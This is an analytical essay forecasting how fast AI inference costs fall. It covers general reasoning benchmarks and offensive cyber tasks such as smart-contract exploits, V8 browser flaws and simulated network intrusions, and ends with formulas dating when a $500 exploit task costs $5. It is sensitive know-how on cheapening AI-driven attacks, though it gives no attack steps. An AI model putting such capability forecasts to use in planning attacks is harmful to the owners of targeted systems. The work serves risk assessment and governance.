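Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues that this training works largely by teaching models to make use of longer reasoning, which makes them more expensive to run. Users bear that expense each time they run a model, unlike the cost of training, which developers pay once.

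Ord, who works at the University of Oxford, bases the argument on charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. When o1 used 100 times more computing to answer AIME questions, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times more computing for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. That is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times more computing.

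Such increases were affordable while reinforcement learning made up a tiny part of the training bill. Once it makes up half, another tenfold increase in spending on it multiplies the whole bill by 5.5. Ord estimated in November 2025 that the leading developers were close to that point, and concluded that most further gains would have to come from spending more on each task.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examined whether costs were already rising, using a chart from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He divided an agent's cost by the time a human engineer would need for the same work. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, the same as the engineer's hourly cost. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 per human hour. Ord treats this as moderate evidence because the chart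 covers few models and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, which might be several times too high.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that these costs may not last. Every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out, so the analysis could not show how the cost of the same work changed later. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year, though its only worked example was the FrontierMath comparison. It also cited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who pointed out that even a high initial cost has to be compared with what a person would charge.

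The two positions are compatible because Ord's data concern the cost of frontier capabilities, not of a fixed capability, and he accepts that users could wait for new capabilities to get cheaper. The charts he examined also show one reason fixed tasks have become cheaper. For the same score, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. He links each step to roughly ten times more reinforcement learning, although for GPT-5 that amount is a guess. If such increases become unaffordable, this cause of cheaper fixed tasks weakens too.

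Epoch AI doubts that the limit is so close. Ord read his slopes from a few charts, some with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and developers may since have found more efficient training methods. Developers' own claims about their 2026 releases support Epoch AI on this point. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 to take a more direct path through a task. The Czech columnist Arsen Lazarevič reports in *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka* that Anthropic says Opus 5.5 needs fewer tokens than Opus 5 for the same work.

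High costs per task would also deter some attackers less than others. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks can pay for long reasoning on each, so more models can do the job.

### What could slow the fall

Providers may be selling below cost. Lazarevič describes an argument by Michal Bláha, founder of the Czech organisation Hlídač státu, that AI companies are underpricing their services to win customers and will have to charge more to recover their investments. Outsiders can't check this, because companies generally don't publish what their models cost to run. But a correction would happen only once. If providers were charging half of what a task costs them and then doubled the price, they would undo about five months of decline at 5-fold a year, or a full year of decline at 2-fold a year.

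A shortage of computing power could last longer. OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than capacity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023, and that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A provider that can sell everything it produces has little reason to cut prices, even when its costs fall. Shortages of memory chips or electricity would have the same effect.

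Distillation may also have a limit. Epoch AI suspects that below some size a model can't be a good general agent however its developer trains it, and notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. Such models also tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so part of the measured price decline may not carry over to other work.

Zhu's index was flat in the first half of 2026, which could be an early sign of a slowdown, but the largest price cuts came just afterwards. The table compares prices per million tokens for successive models in four product lines. The figures come from Woolf and, for November, from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The third price in each cell is for rereading stored text.

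| Product line | Earlier model: input / output / stored | Later model: input / output / stored |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $6 / $0.10 (June) | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 (September) |
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 / $0.50 (June) | $2 / $10 / $0.10 (September) |
| Anthropic Opus | $5 / $25 / $0.50 (July) | $4 / $20 / $0.20 (September) |
| Anthropic Fable | $10 / $50 / $1 (June) | $8 / $40 / $0.20 (November) |

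The average price customers paid per token also fell. Woolf reproduces data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, showing that by October it was 43% of its April 2026 level. This drop of about 2.3-fold in half a year reflects both price cuts and customers switching to other models.

Price changes in November were smaller and more mixed. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at 20% less than Fable 5.1. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below the first Astra but left the Sol line's input and output prices unchanged. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 for input and $10 for output, with both prices due to double after 30 November. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 129 price cuts and 123 rises on the marketplace OpenRouter, while 83% of paid models kept the same price all month. The count excludes savings from new models.

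### What could speed it up

AI models have begun to help make AI cheaper. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote much of the low-level code behind the 20% saving and ran hundreds of experiments to improve its own draft model. The company expects such gains to accelerate. But software can't push a chip beyond its peak speed, so the gains must eventually shrink unless AI also finds ways to train smaller models or shorten their reasoning.

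*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found input prices ranging from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, which implies that switching to a smaller model, where one is good enough, can save far more than waiting for a price cut. OpenAI claims that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall in a year. A model specialised in one kind of work could in principle be smaller still, since it needn't be good at anything else. The main reason for doubt is the brittleness that Epoch AI describes, especially on long tasks, where one mistake can ruin an attempt.

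Recent cuts to the price of rereading stored text also favour agents, which do so much of it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens drive the cost of coding agents. In the Sol line, the price of rereading stored text fell fivefold, compared with 2.5-fold for new input and threefold for output. Woolf estimates that rereading accounts for 96% to 99% of spending on coding agents, but this looks too high for typical work. If it were right, the Opus 5.5 prices would have cut an agent's bill by almost 60%. Lazarevič reports that Anthropic puts the saving on a typical task at about 40%, which implies that rereading accounts for at most half of the spending.

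### Three rates for the next two years

The same multiplication can be used to build forward rates. The inputs below are judgements, though most come from the ranges above.

| | Algorithms | Hardware | Markup | Annual decline factor | Fall over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.5 | 1.36 | 1 | **2** | 4-fold |
| Middle | 3.3 | 1.49 | 1 | **5** | 25-fold |
| Fast | 4 | 1.66 | 2 | **13** | 169-fold |

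The slow rate combines the low end of the interval for algorithms on GPQA Diamond with the low end of Epoch AI's interval for chips, and assumes that markups fall no further. It is close to Zhu's estimates of how fast token prices fall at constant capability, which range from a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 a year depending on how measurement error is handled. It therefore fits a future where tokens keep getting cheaper but the number agents need stops falling. The price could fall even more slowly if computing became scarce.

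The middle rate assumes that algorithms and chips keep improving about as fast as they have recently, and that markups stay the same. Three independent figures are close to this rate: the FrontierMath example, the bottom of Epoch AI's rough range, and the 4.7-fold fall that Emberson and Roodman measured for scores first reached two years earlier. The middle rate is the best single choice for a two-year projection.

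The fast rate matches Emberson and Roodman's average and is a little below OpenAI's claim for Luna. It depends on AI-assisted research speeding up algorithmic progress by about a fifth, chips improving at the top of Epoch AI's interval, and markups halving every year. The markup assumption is the weakest, because a provider would have to start out charging at least four times its costs to halve its markup twice without selling below cost. A markup that high is more plausible while a capability has few sellers, so the fast rate is more realistic for the first year after the capability appears than for the second.

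## Has the cost of the same cyber task fallen at the same rate?

The rates of 2, 5 and 13 a year are based mostly on science questions, mathematics and general token prices. Checking them against cyber work would require a series of costs for one fixed attack task, and nobody appears to have published a series that covers even a full year. The published data cover a few months at a time. Some are in tokens, some are in dollars, and some record only how far each model got before its budget ran out.

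### Tokens per smart-contract exploit

The best token data come from a benchmark that Xiao and colleagues built from 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has 60 minutes to find the flaw in a contract and write a program that exploits it on a simulated blockchain. It succeeds if its balance grows by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. The researchers estimated how many tokens four generations of Claude models needed per successful exploit, using contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended.

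They describe the fall in three ways, which imply very different annual rates.

| Reported fall in tokens | Period | Calculation | Annual decline factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.2%, over four generations | 6 months | (1 ÷ 0.298)² | about 11 |
| 65.8%, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 | just under 6 months | (1 ÷ 0.342)² | about 8.5 |
| 22% per generation | 2 months | (1 ÷ 0.78)⁶ | about 4.4 |

The last figure, a fall of 22% per generation, doesn't fit the other two. Four generations have three steps between them, and three successive falls of 22% make a total fall of only 53%, not 65.8%. The 22% is probably either 65.8% divided by three, which is the wrong way to average percentage falls, or the average of three very uneven steps. A steady fall of 30% per generation would produce the 65.8%, and its annual factor is also about 8.5, so the range to use is 8.5 to 11.

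The price per token also fell. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4, and $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5. Using a third of the tokens at a third of the price cut the cost of a successful exploit about 9- to 10-fold in six months.

Over a full year, that pace would give a 77- to 101-fold fall, but the price cut happened only once. Opus 5 still cost the same as Opus 4.5 in July 2026, so it is safer to count only the fall that had already happened. Because Opus 4.5 stayed on sale, the same exploits cost at least 9 times less in May 2026 than they had with Opus 4 a year earlier, even if no later model improved on it. The lowest available price may have fallen less, since Opus 4 was expensive and a buyer who started with a cheaper model that could do the same work would have saved less.

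The series also leaves out failed attempts, because it counts tokens only for contracts that a model exploited. Over about a year, the share of contracts in the set that agents could exploit rose from 2% to 56%. The cost per success across the whole set therefore almost certainly fell faster than the tokens per exploit. Newer models also solve harder contracts, which are likely to take more tokens, so the series probably understates progress for that reason too.

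Xiao and colleagues estimated tokens by dividing the number of characters by four. The error largely cancels out when comparing models if each writes a similar mix of text and code. But if they counted each transcript only once, their estimate leaves out the cost of rereading the history at every turn. An agent that finishes in a third as many turns rereads a shorter history fewer times, which cuts the rereading by a factor of about nine.

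All these figures rest on at most 19 contracts, the number that any agent exploited. Successes can also differ in value. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated money, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by applying the same flaw more widely. The benchmark counts each as one success, so the cost per success omits part of the newer model's advantage.

### A browser flaw that became findable

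Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports the cost of repeated searches for one critical flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Xint says the flaw was not in the training data of the seven models tested. At first, the best model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. A model then found it for $43 in July 2026, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint dates the failed search both to May and to "eight months ago".

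Xint sells AI tools that search customers' software for flaws, so it benefits when people believe that ordinary attackers can find serious flaws cheaply. It also chose which flaw to use and which results to publicise, though the figures may still be right. Xint says on its own blog that the model is "the cheapest input in the bill" for finding vulnerabilities. If so, $4.24 is only a small part of the cost of a working search.

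The cost fell tenfold between July and September, but for several reasons these figures can't support an annual rate. At that pace, the cost would fall about a millionfold in a year, and finding the flaw would cost less than a thousandth of a cent.

The best model at the time failed after spending $350. We don't know what a success would have cost then, so the drop from $350 to $43 is not an eightfold fall in the cost of success. The later drop may come from a one-time gain in success rate. When a model first becomes able to do a task, its success rate may jump from 2% to 40%, which alone makes each success 20 times cheaper. After that, the rate can rise only another 2.5-fold before it reaches 100%. Price cuts may also have contributed, since OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna five times cheaper on 30 July, between the two successful tests.

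Luck also matters more with a single flaw. The $4.24 may be the cost of one successful run, excluding any failed runs, and picking the cheapest success among several models makes a lucky result more likely.

Rerunning the test next year wouldn't fully solve the problem, because later models' training data may include descriptions of the flaw. A suite of many tasks can reduce the effect of luck, but it is just as exposed to this contamination.

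Other repeated tests suggest that AI models have only recently become able to do many cyber tasks. Anthropic gave six models three attempts each at 18 browser flaws that developers had already fixed, and asked for a program that would trigger each flaw in the unfixed version. Opus 4.5 managed 2, Opus 4.8 managed 11, and Mythos Preview managed 14. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that 55% of the models the security company Forescout tested in 2025 failed basic vulnerability research, while all of those it tested in 2026 succeeded. The test tasks cost less than $0.70 with the open-weight model DeepSeek 3.2. Neither test can show how fast the cost fell, because neither has an earlier price for comparison.

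### Progress on a fixed budget

AISI has repeated its cyber tests on many more models, but it fixes the token budget and measures how much each model achieves. One test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with four subnetworks and about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's paper on multi-step attack scenarios reports that, with 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

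Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens gained about six steps, and switching to Mythos Preview gained another six. AISI compares how many steps the models complete on the same token budget, but the change in the cost of a fixed task depends on how many fewer tokens the newer model needs to reach the same step. If Mythos Preview also gains about six steps from a tenfold increase in tokens, it would reach step 16 with 10 million tokens, compared with 100 million for Opus 4.6.

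The saving in dollars would be much smaller than the saving in tokens. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Mythos Preview costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about five times the price of Opus 4.6. Using a tenth of the tokens at five times the price would halve the cost.

The conversion doesn't work where extra tokens don't help. McFadyen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on the range before using 100 million tokens, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. The later steps therefore had no price until a better model could complete them. Budget limits seem to matter more on the capture-the-flag tasks, where all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token cap.

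Completing the whole range is a fixed task, and AISI has tested two versions of Mythos Preview on it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the first version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of an attempt that uses all 100 million tokens at roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. At five times the price per token and with the same mix of tokens, that attempt would cost about $425 with Mythos Preview. The cost per completion would then have fallen from about $1,400 to $700 between the two versions, with no change in token prices.

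Ten attempts per model are too few to be sure that a difference of three successes reflects a difference in capability. Two identical models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 also changed between publications, from 1 completion in 10 attempts (as reported by the newsletter Resilient Cyber) to 3 in 10.

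### What the task-length trend implies about price

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. It gives every model 2.5 million tokens per task and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which measured the length at 50% success, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

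The price decline this implies depends on how quickly token use grows with task length. If a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens, a model that can handle tasks twice as long on the same token budget needs half as many tokens for the old tasks. If the task length a model can handle on that budget doubles every 4.7 months, the tokens needed for a fixed task fall by a factor of 5.9 each year, or 2.8 if it doubles every eight months.

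However, the number of tokens may grow faster than task length. AISI's earlier comparison found that one-minute tasks need thousands of tokens and hour-long tasks need millions, which is about 1,000 times as many for a task 60 times as long. If so, being able to handle tasks twice as long is equivalent to using less than a third as many tokens on the old ones. A doubling time of 4.7 months would then mean that the same task needs about 20 times fewer tokens each year. These token counts are only orders of magnitude, so the difference between 6 and 20 mostly reflects uncertainty about how token use grows with task length.

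The task lengths are uncertain too. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the suite can no longer measure those models properly.

McFadyen and colleagues tested more directly whether newer models need fewer tokens, using tasks that a model solved in at least two of five attempts. Newer models used fewer output tokens on four of the six benchmarks, with the largest reduction on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. The reduction was similar when the researchers kept only tasks that every model could solve, which comes close to holding the task constant. Newer models also succeeded more reliably on the capture-the-flag tasks they could solve, which lowers the cost per success. But the researchers counted only output tokens, and input tokens account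 for much of an agent's cost.

### Cheaper models on the same tasks

The best dollar comparison comes from AISI's study of open-weight models. AISI matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well on short cyber tasks. It then compared their costs on tasks that both solved on every attempt, so failures don't affect either figure.

On the tasks shared by Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, released four months later, the cost per task fell 2.5-fold, from $15.17 to $6.12. On those shared by Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, it fell 45-fold, from $12.50 to $0.28. The second fall comes from DeepSeek's very low token prices. A range attempt with 100 million tokens cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5, a 71-fold difference. Since the cost per task fell only 45-fold, V4-Pro probably used more tokens than Opus 4.5 did.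 AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual bills may differ.

The savings were smaller on the network range. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, for $46 per attempt instead of $85, a 1.8-fold fall. V4-Pro's $1.19 is not comparable because the model completed fewer steps than Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the leading models. V4-Pro's weaker performance fits the concern that cheap models are unreliable on long tasks, although AISI gives its range results less weight because it has only a few ranges.

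The capture-the-flag tests by Kassianik and colleagues compare costs at a single date, so they don't measure how prices change over time. In July 2026, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash each solved about 76% of the 39 challenges, at $3.18 and $1.03 per solved challenge respectively. Switching from Opus to DeepSeek would have saved a buyer about two-thirds.

GPT-5.6 Luna allows one simple comparison over time. It solved 79.5% of the challenges at $1.31 per solved challenge, shortly before OpenAI cut its price by 80%. If it used the same number of tokens after the cut, each solved challenge would have cost $0.26. The lowest price for solving about three-quarters of the challenges would then have fallen almost fourfold immediately.

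GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge in these tests, at $0.42, but that figure is misleading because the model solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It refused in 106 of 117 attempts, usually before the attempt had cost much. Anyone who tracked cost per success without also fixing the success rate would mistake these refusals for a fall in price.

Some widely quoted comparisons have a similar problem. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that testing on a benchmark of V8 flaws cost about $36,428 for Mythos Preview and $3,075 for GPT-5.5. But without human hints, Mythos Preview scored 9.55 out of 16 and GPT-5.5 scored only 4.30, so the cheaper run achieved much less. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* describes an agent that found 21 flaws in the video software FFmpeg for about $1,000, roughly a tenth of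 the cost of an earlier search by Mythos Preview. The two searches reported different flaws, and we don't know how much it would have cost the second agent to find the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

### Small models and flaws that someone else found

Results reported by the security company AISLE would imply a far larger fall if read as a price comparison. AISLE tested eight models on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which Anthropic had presented as a major discovery by Mythos Preview. All eight detected the flaw, according to Resilient Cyber. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens, less than a two-hundredth of Mythos Preview's input price. Another small open-weight model recovered the core of the OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had found in a search that cost almost $20,000. Resilient Cyber concludes that finding vulnerabilities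 at scale no longer depends on access to the strongest models.

AISLE, however, had shown the models the relevant code. Mythos Preview had to search for the flaw among a lot of other code, and most of the cost of a search goes on code that turns out to be sound. Recognising a flaw in a passage already picked out is a much smaller task. The two prices are for different tasks, so we can't divide one by the other to get a rate of decline.

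An attacker could show a small model every piece of code in turn, as a defender of AISLE's claim might point out, but checking the false alarms could cost far more than reading the code. Reading 100 million tokens at $0.11 per million would cost $11. Suppose the system has 50,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw, and the model wrongly flags 2% of the others. The attacker then has about 1,000 false alarms to rule out, which would cost about $5,000 at $5 each. A test that uses only flawed code can't measure how often the model raises false alarms.

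Software around the model can do some of this checking, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it contributes. The researchers planted nine flaws in a program and gave it to a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Inside a pipeline with handwritten detection rules and automatic crash tests, the model found all nine. Without the handcrafted parts, it found none that a crash could confirm. This supports AISLE's wider argument that the system around a model matters more than the model, but it means that the price of a small model's tokens excludes much of what the search depends on.

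Scaffolds also make it harder to hold a cyber task constant over time. Riegler and colleagues cite research in which one model's success rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the scaffold. If evaluators use a better scaffold in a later test, cost per success can fall even if the model and its price stay the same. Attackers benefit from that fall too, so a projection should include it, but a rate based on token prices alone won't.

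Hacktron's *Why Mythos Doesn’t Matter to Us* offers better support for small models, because no human told its automated search where to look. The company, which sells automated security testing, tested whether different models could find flaws a researcher had already discovered in a login tool. Small models run several times found more flaws per dollar than large models. Hacktron illustrates this with an invented example: if a large model finds a flaw 90% of the time and a small one finds it 50% of the time at a tenth of the cost, the small model's cost per success is 5.6 times lower. Hacktron accepts that large models may still be necessary for browsers and for kernels, the central part of an operating system. AISLE's examples came from operating systems, so Hacktron's result doesn't settle that dispute.

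### How cyber compares with the general rates

Converting a two-month fall in cost to an annual rate can give absurd results, as it does for Xint's flaw. The table instead shows how far the cost would have fallen over each interval at the general rates of 5- to 13-fold a year.

| Cyber task | Interval | Measured fall in cost | Expected fall at the general rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contracts, Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 | 6 months | 9- to 10-fold | 2.2- to 3.6-fold |
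| AISI's short tasks, Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 2.5-fold | 1.7- to 2.4-fold |
| AISI's short tasks, Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | 45-fold | 2.0- to 2.9-fold |
| AISI's network range, Opus 4.5 to GLM-5.2 | 7 months | 1.8-fold | 2.6- to 4.5-fold |
| Xint's browser flaw | 2 months | 10-fold | 1.3- to 1.5-fold |

Four of the five costs fell faster than the general rates, but these cases are not a fair sample. Most start with an expensive model soon after the task became possible, when costs on the general benchmarks also fall fastest. Companies and researchers are also more likely to publicise a large fall than a small one.

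The evidence gives no reason to think that short, self-contained cyber tasks get cheaper more slowly than science or mathematics questions. We can't determine whether their cost falls by a factor closer to 5 or 13 a year in the long run, because no interval is longer than seven months and the spread in the results is much wider than the gap between those two rates. For these tasks, a factor of 5 a year is probably a cautious estimate for the first year and a reasonable one for the second.

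The network range is the only case where the cost fell more slowly than the general rates, and it is also the case most like a real intrusion. The cost fell 1.8-fold in seven months, or about 2.9-fold a year. This compares only two models on one range, so it can't establish a separate rate for long attacks. Still, a projection for an attack with many steps should give more weight to rates between 2-fold and 5-fold a year than a projection for a short task would.

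## How long until a task that costs hundreds of dollars costs a few?

To turn an annual decline factor into a date, a forecaster needs two more numbers: what the task costs now and how cheap it has to become. If a success costs C₀ today and the cost falls by a factor of d each year, then after t years it costs

**C(t) = C₀ ÷ d^t**

Setting C(t) equal to a target cost, C*, and solving for t gives the waiting time T in years:

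**T = ln(C₀ ÷ C*) ÷ ln(d)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A fall from $500 to $5 is 100-fold, so it takes two years if d is 10. For other values of d, the logarithms give the number of years, which is rarely a whole number.

The formula counts time from the date of the test. If d is 5 and the result is published six months later, the published cost is already about 2.2 times the current cost. The formula covers only the cost of running the model, and an attacker's other expenses may not fall at all.

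### Starting costs in recent reports

Published costs for AI agents range from under $1 to more than $2,000 per task. Most of the difference comes from the tasks, but some of it comes from what each report counts.

The lowest figures come from a joint test by Irregular and Wiz, a cloud security company. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) reported that AI agents completed the challenges for under $50, while people would typically have cost close to $100,000. The $50 is probably the total for the whole set rather than the cost per task. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, six of the ten challenges cost under $1 per success, three cost between $1 and $10, and no agent solved the tenth. At those rates, one success on each of the nine solved challenges would cost at most $36 altogether. The $100,000 may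 also be a total, since the bounties listed beside the challenges add up to $92,300.

Wiz Research and Irregular included failed attempts in their costs, but not building the agent, adapting it to a target or paying the people involved. They also told the agents which website to attack. When they gave the agents the whole domain and let them choose, each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The models all dated from 2025, so the cost had already fallen to a few dollars for common kinds of web flaw by the end of that year.

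Writing an exploit, a program that makes use of a flaw, costs more when there is no public example to copy. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), security researcher Sean Heelan described agents that wrote exploits for a newly discovered flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He capped each run at 30 million tokens, or about $30 with Claude Opus 4.5, and gave each agent ten runs. This budget was more than enough for every task except the hardest, which took GPT-5.2 50 million tokens and just over three hours.

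The successful run on the hardest task cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel and puts the true cost closer to $150. This doesn't include the cost of finding the flaw, which another of his agents had already done. He also warns that the equivalent software in Chrome or Firefox is at least ten times more complex than QuickJS.

Carlini and colleagues describe two exploits that Mythos Preview had written by the spring for known flaws in Linux, one for under $1,000 and the other for under $2,000. They chose these two from 40 attempts, more than half of which succeeded. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, counting them would less than double the cost per success.

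Hacktron's *Security research & insights* describes a Chrome exploit that took Claude Opus a week, 2.3 billion tokens and $2,283 in fees. A person also spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. The decline factor applies to the $2,283 but not to the 20 hours, although a better model might need less help.

Heelan and Hacktron both paid about $1 per million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. AISI's estimate of $85 for a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 works out to $0.85 per million. So $1 per million is a reasonable first guess when a report from early 2026 gives only a token count for a model of this class.

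### A $500 task

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is the best basis for a starting cost in the hundreds of dollars because it counts every run. It tested nine models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 software. It gave each model the code change that had fixed the flaw and up to 300 turns to write an exploit, and repeated each test three times. The highest of its 16 levels of success was running code of the attacker's choice.

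Mythos Preview reached that level on 18 of the 41 flaws, at an average of $203.93 per run, or about $25,000 for all 123 runs. Two of the three runs succeeded on a typical flaw among the 18, which suggests about 36 successes at roughly $700 each. Much of the money went on the 23 flaws that the model never fully exploited. Without them, each success would cost about $300, assuming runs cost the same on every flaw. A starting cost of $500 is midway between these estimates.

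The Decoder reported that testing Mythos Preview cost $36,428 for 122 runs, or $298.59 per run, which would give a higher starting cost. Lee and Brumley report the same average for a separate set of runs, in which the test software sent the model reminders if it seemed stuck or stopped early. The reminders raised the cost by almost half, and the model reached the highest level on 16 flaws instead of 18.

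The table shows how long a task that cost $500 in May 2026 would take to reach $5.

| Annual decline factor | Where the rate comes from | Years to $5 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | Zhu's index of the whole market | 9.0 | May 2035 |
| 2 | Slow forward rate | 6.6 | January 2033 |
| 3 | Close to the fall on AISI's network range | 4.2 | July 2030 |
| 5 | Middle forward rate | 2.9 | March 2029 |
| 10 | Top of Gundlach and colleagues' range | 2.0 | May 2028 |
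| 13 | Fast forward rate | 1.8 | March 2028 |
| 40 | Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for GPT-4's science score | 1.25 | August 2027 |

The middle rate gives early 2029, the best single estimate for a task of this kind. The first and last rows are less useful, because one averages over a whole market and the other comes from a single short series.

The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. On general benchmarks, costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a score. If the cost of the $500 task fell 13-fold in the first year and 5-fold a year after that, it would be $38 after one year and $5 after about 2.3 years. If it fell 5-fold a year for two years and then 2-fold a year, it would take four years to reach $5. For an attack with many steps, the evidence points to a fall of between 2-fold and 5-fold a year. At a constant rate in that range, the cost would take 2.9 to 6.6 years to fall from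 $500 to $5.

Prices also tend to drop suddenly, usually when a new model comes out. Suppose they fell fivefold once a year and stayed flat in between. The $500 task would cost $100 after the first drop, $20 after the second and $4 after the third. The third drop would come in about two years if the first were about to happen, but in three years if the first were a year away. Even a forecaster who knew the average rate exactly could therefore be wrong by some months.

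### How much a wrong starting cost matters

The estimate of $500 could easily be wrong by a factor of 2 or 3. This table shows how many years it would take to reach $5 if the true starting cost were a third as high or three times as high.

| Starting cost | Slow rate (2) | Middle rate (5) | Fast rate (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $167 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| $500 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| $1,500 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

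At the middle rate, doubling the starting cost delays the date by about five months, and tripling it by about eight. Moving from the middle rate to the slow one delays the date by almost four years. An error in the starting cost would cause that long a delay at the middle rate only if the task actually cost about $220,000 today instead of $500.

The reported costs also show that the date depends more on the rate of price decline than on the starting cost. Hacktron's Chrome exploit cost about 15 times as much as Heelan's hardest task. At the middle rate, Heelan's task would cost $5 after 2.1 years and Hacktron's after 3.8, a difference of 1.7 years. Across the three rates, the time for Heelan's task alone would range from 1.3 to 4.9 years, a difference of 3.6 years.

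The starting cost matters so little because it enters the formula through a logarithm. A threefold error in it lengthens or shortens the wait by a fixed amount, ln(3) ÷ ln(d), however far the cost has to fall, while an error in the rate changes the whole wait in proportion. The error in the starting cost can matter more when the cost doesn't have far to fall. If a task seems to cost $15 and the target is $5, a threefold error could mean it already costs $5.

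The target cost is often uncertain too. If the target were $15 instead of $5, the date would move up by the same eight months at the middle rate.

### From two uncertainties to a range of dates

The simplest range combines the extremes in the table. If the task costs $167 and its price falls at the fast rate, it reaches $5 in 1.4 years. If it costs $1,500 and its price falls at the slow rate, it takes 8.2 years. This range is too wide for most purposes, because the estimates of cost and rate are unlikely to both be wrong by that much in the same direction.

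A better method gives a probability for each date. Let L stand for ln(C₀ ÷ C*), which measures how far the cost has to fall, and let r stand for ln(d), which measures how far it falls each year. The cost has reached the target by time t if r × t is at least L. Suppose that the errors in L and r are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations s_L and s_r. Then the probability that the task has reached the target by time t is

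**P(t) = Φ[(r × t − L) ÷ √(s_r² × t² + s_L²)]**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which statistical tables and spreadsheets provide.

To use the formula, a forecaster must decide how likely the true values are to fall within the chosen ranges. Suppose the rate has an 80% chance of lying between 2 and 13, and the starting cost has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 3 of $500. An 80% range covers about 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the middle, so s_r is about 0.73 and s_L about 0.86. The central values are r = ln(5), or 1.61, and L = ln(100), or 4.61.

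| Years after the test | Probability that the task costs $5 or less |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 1% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 7 | 90% |

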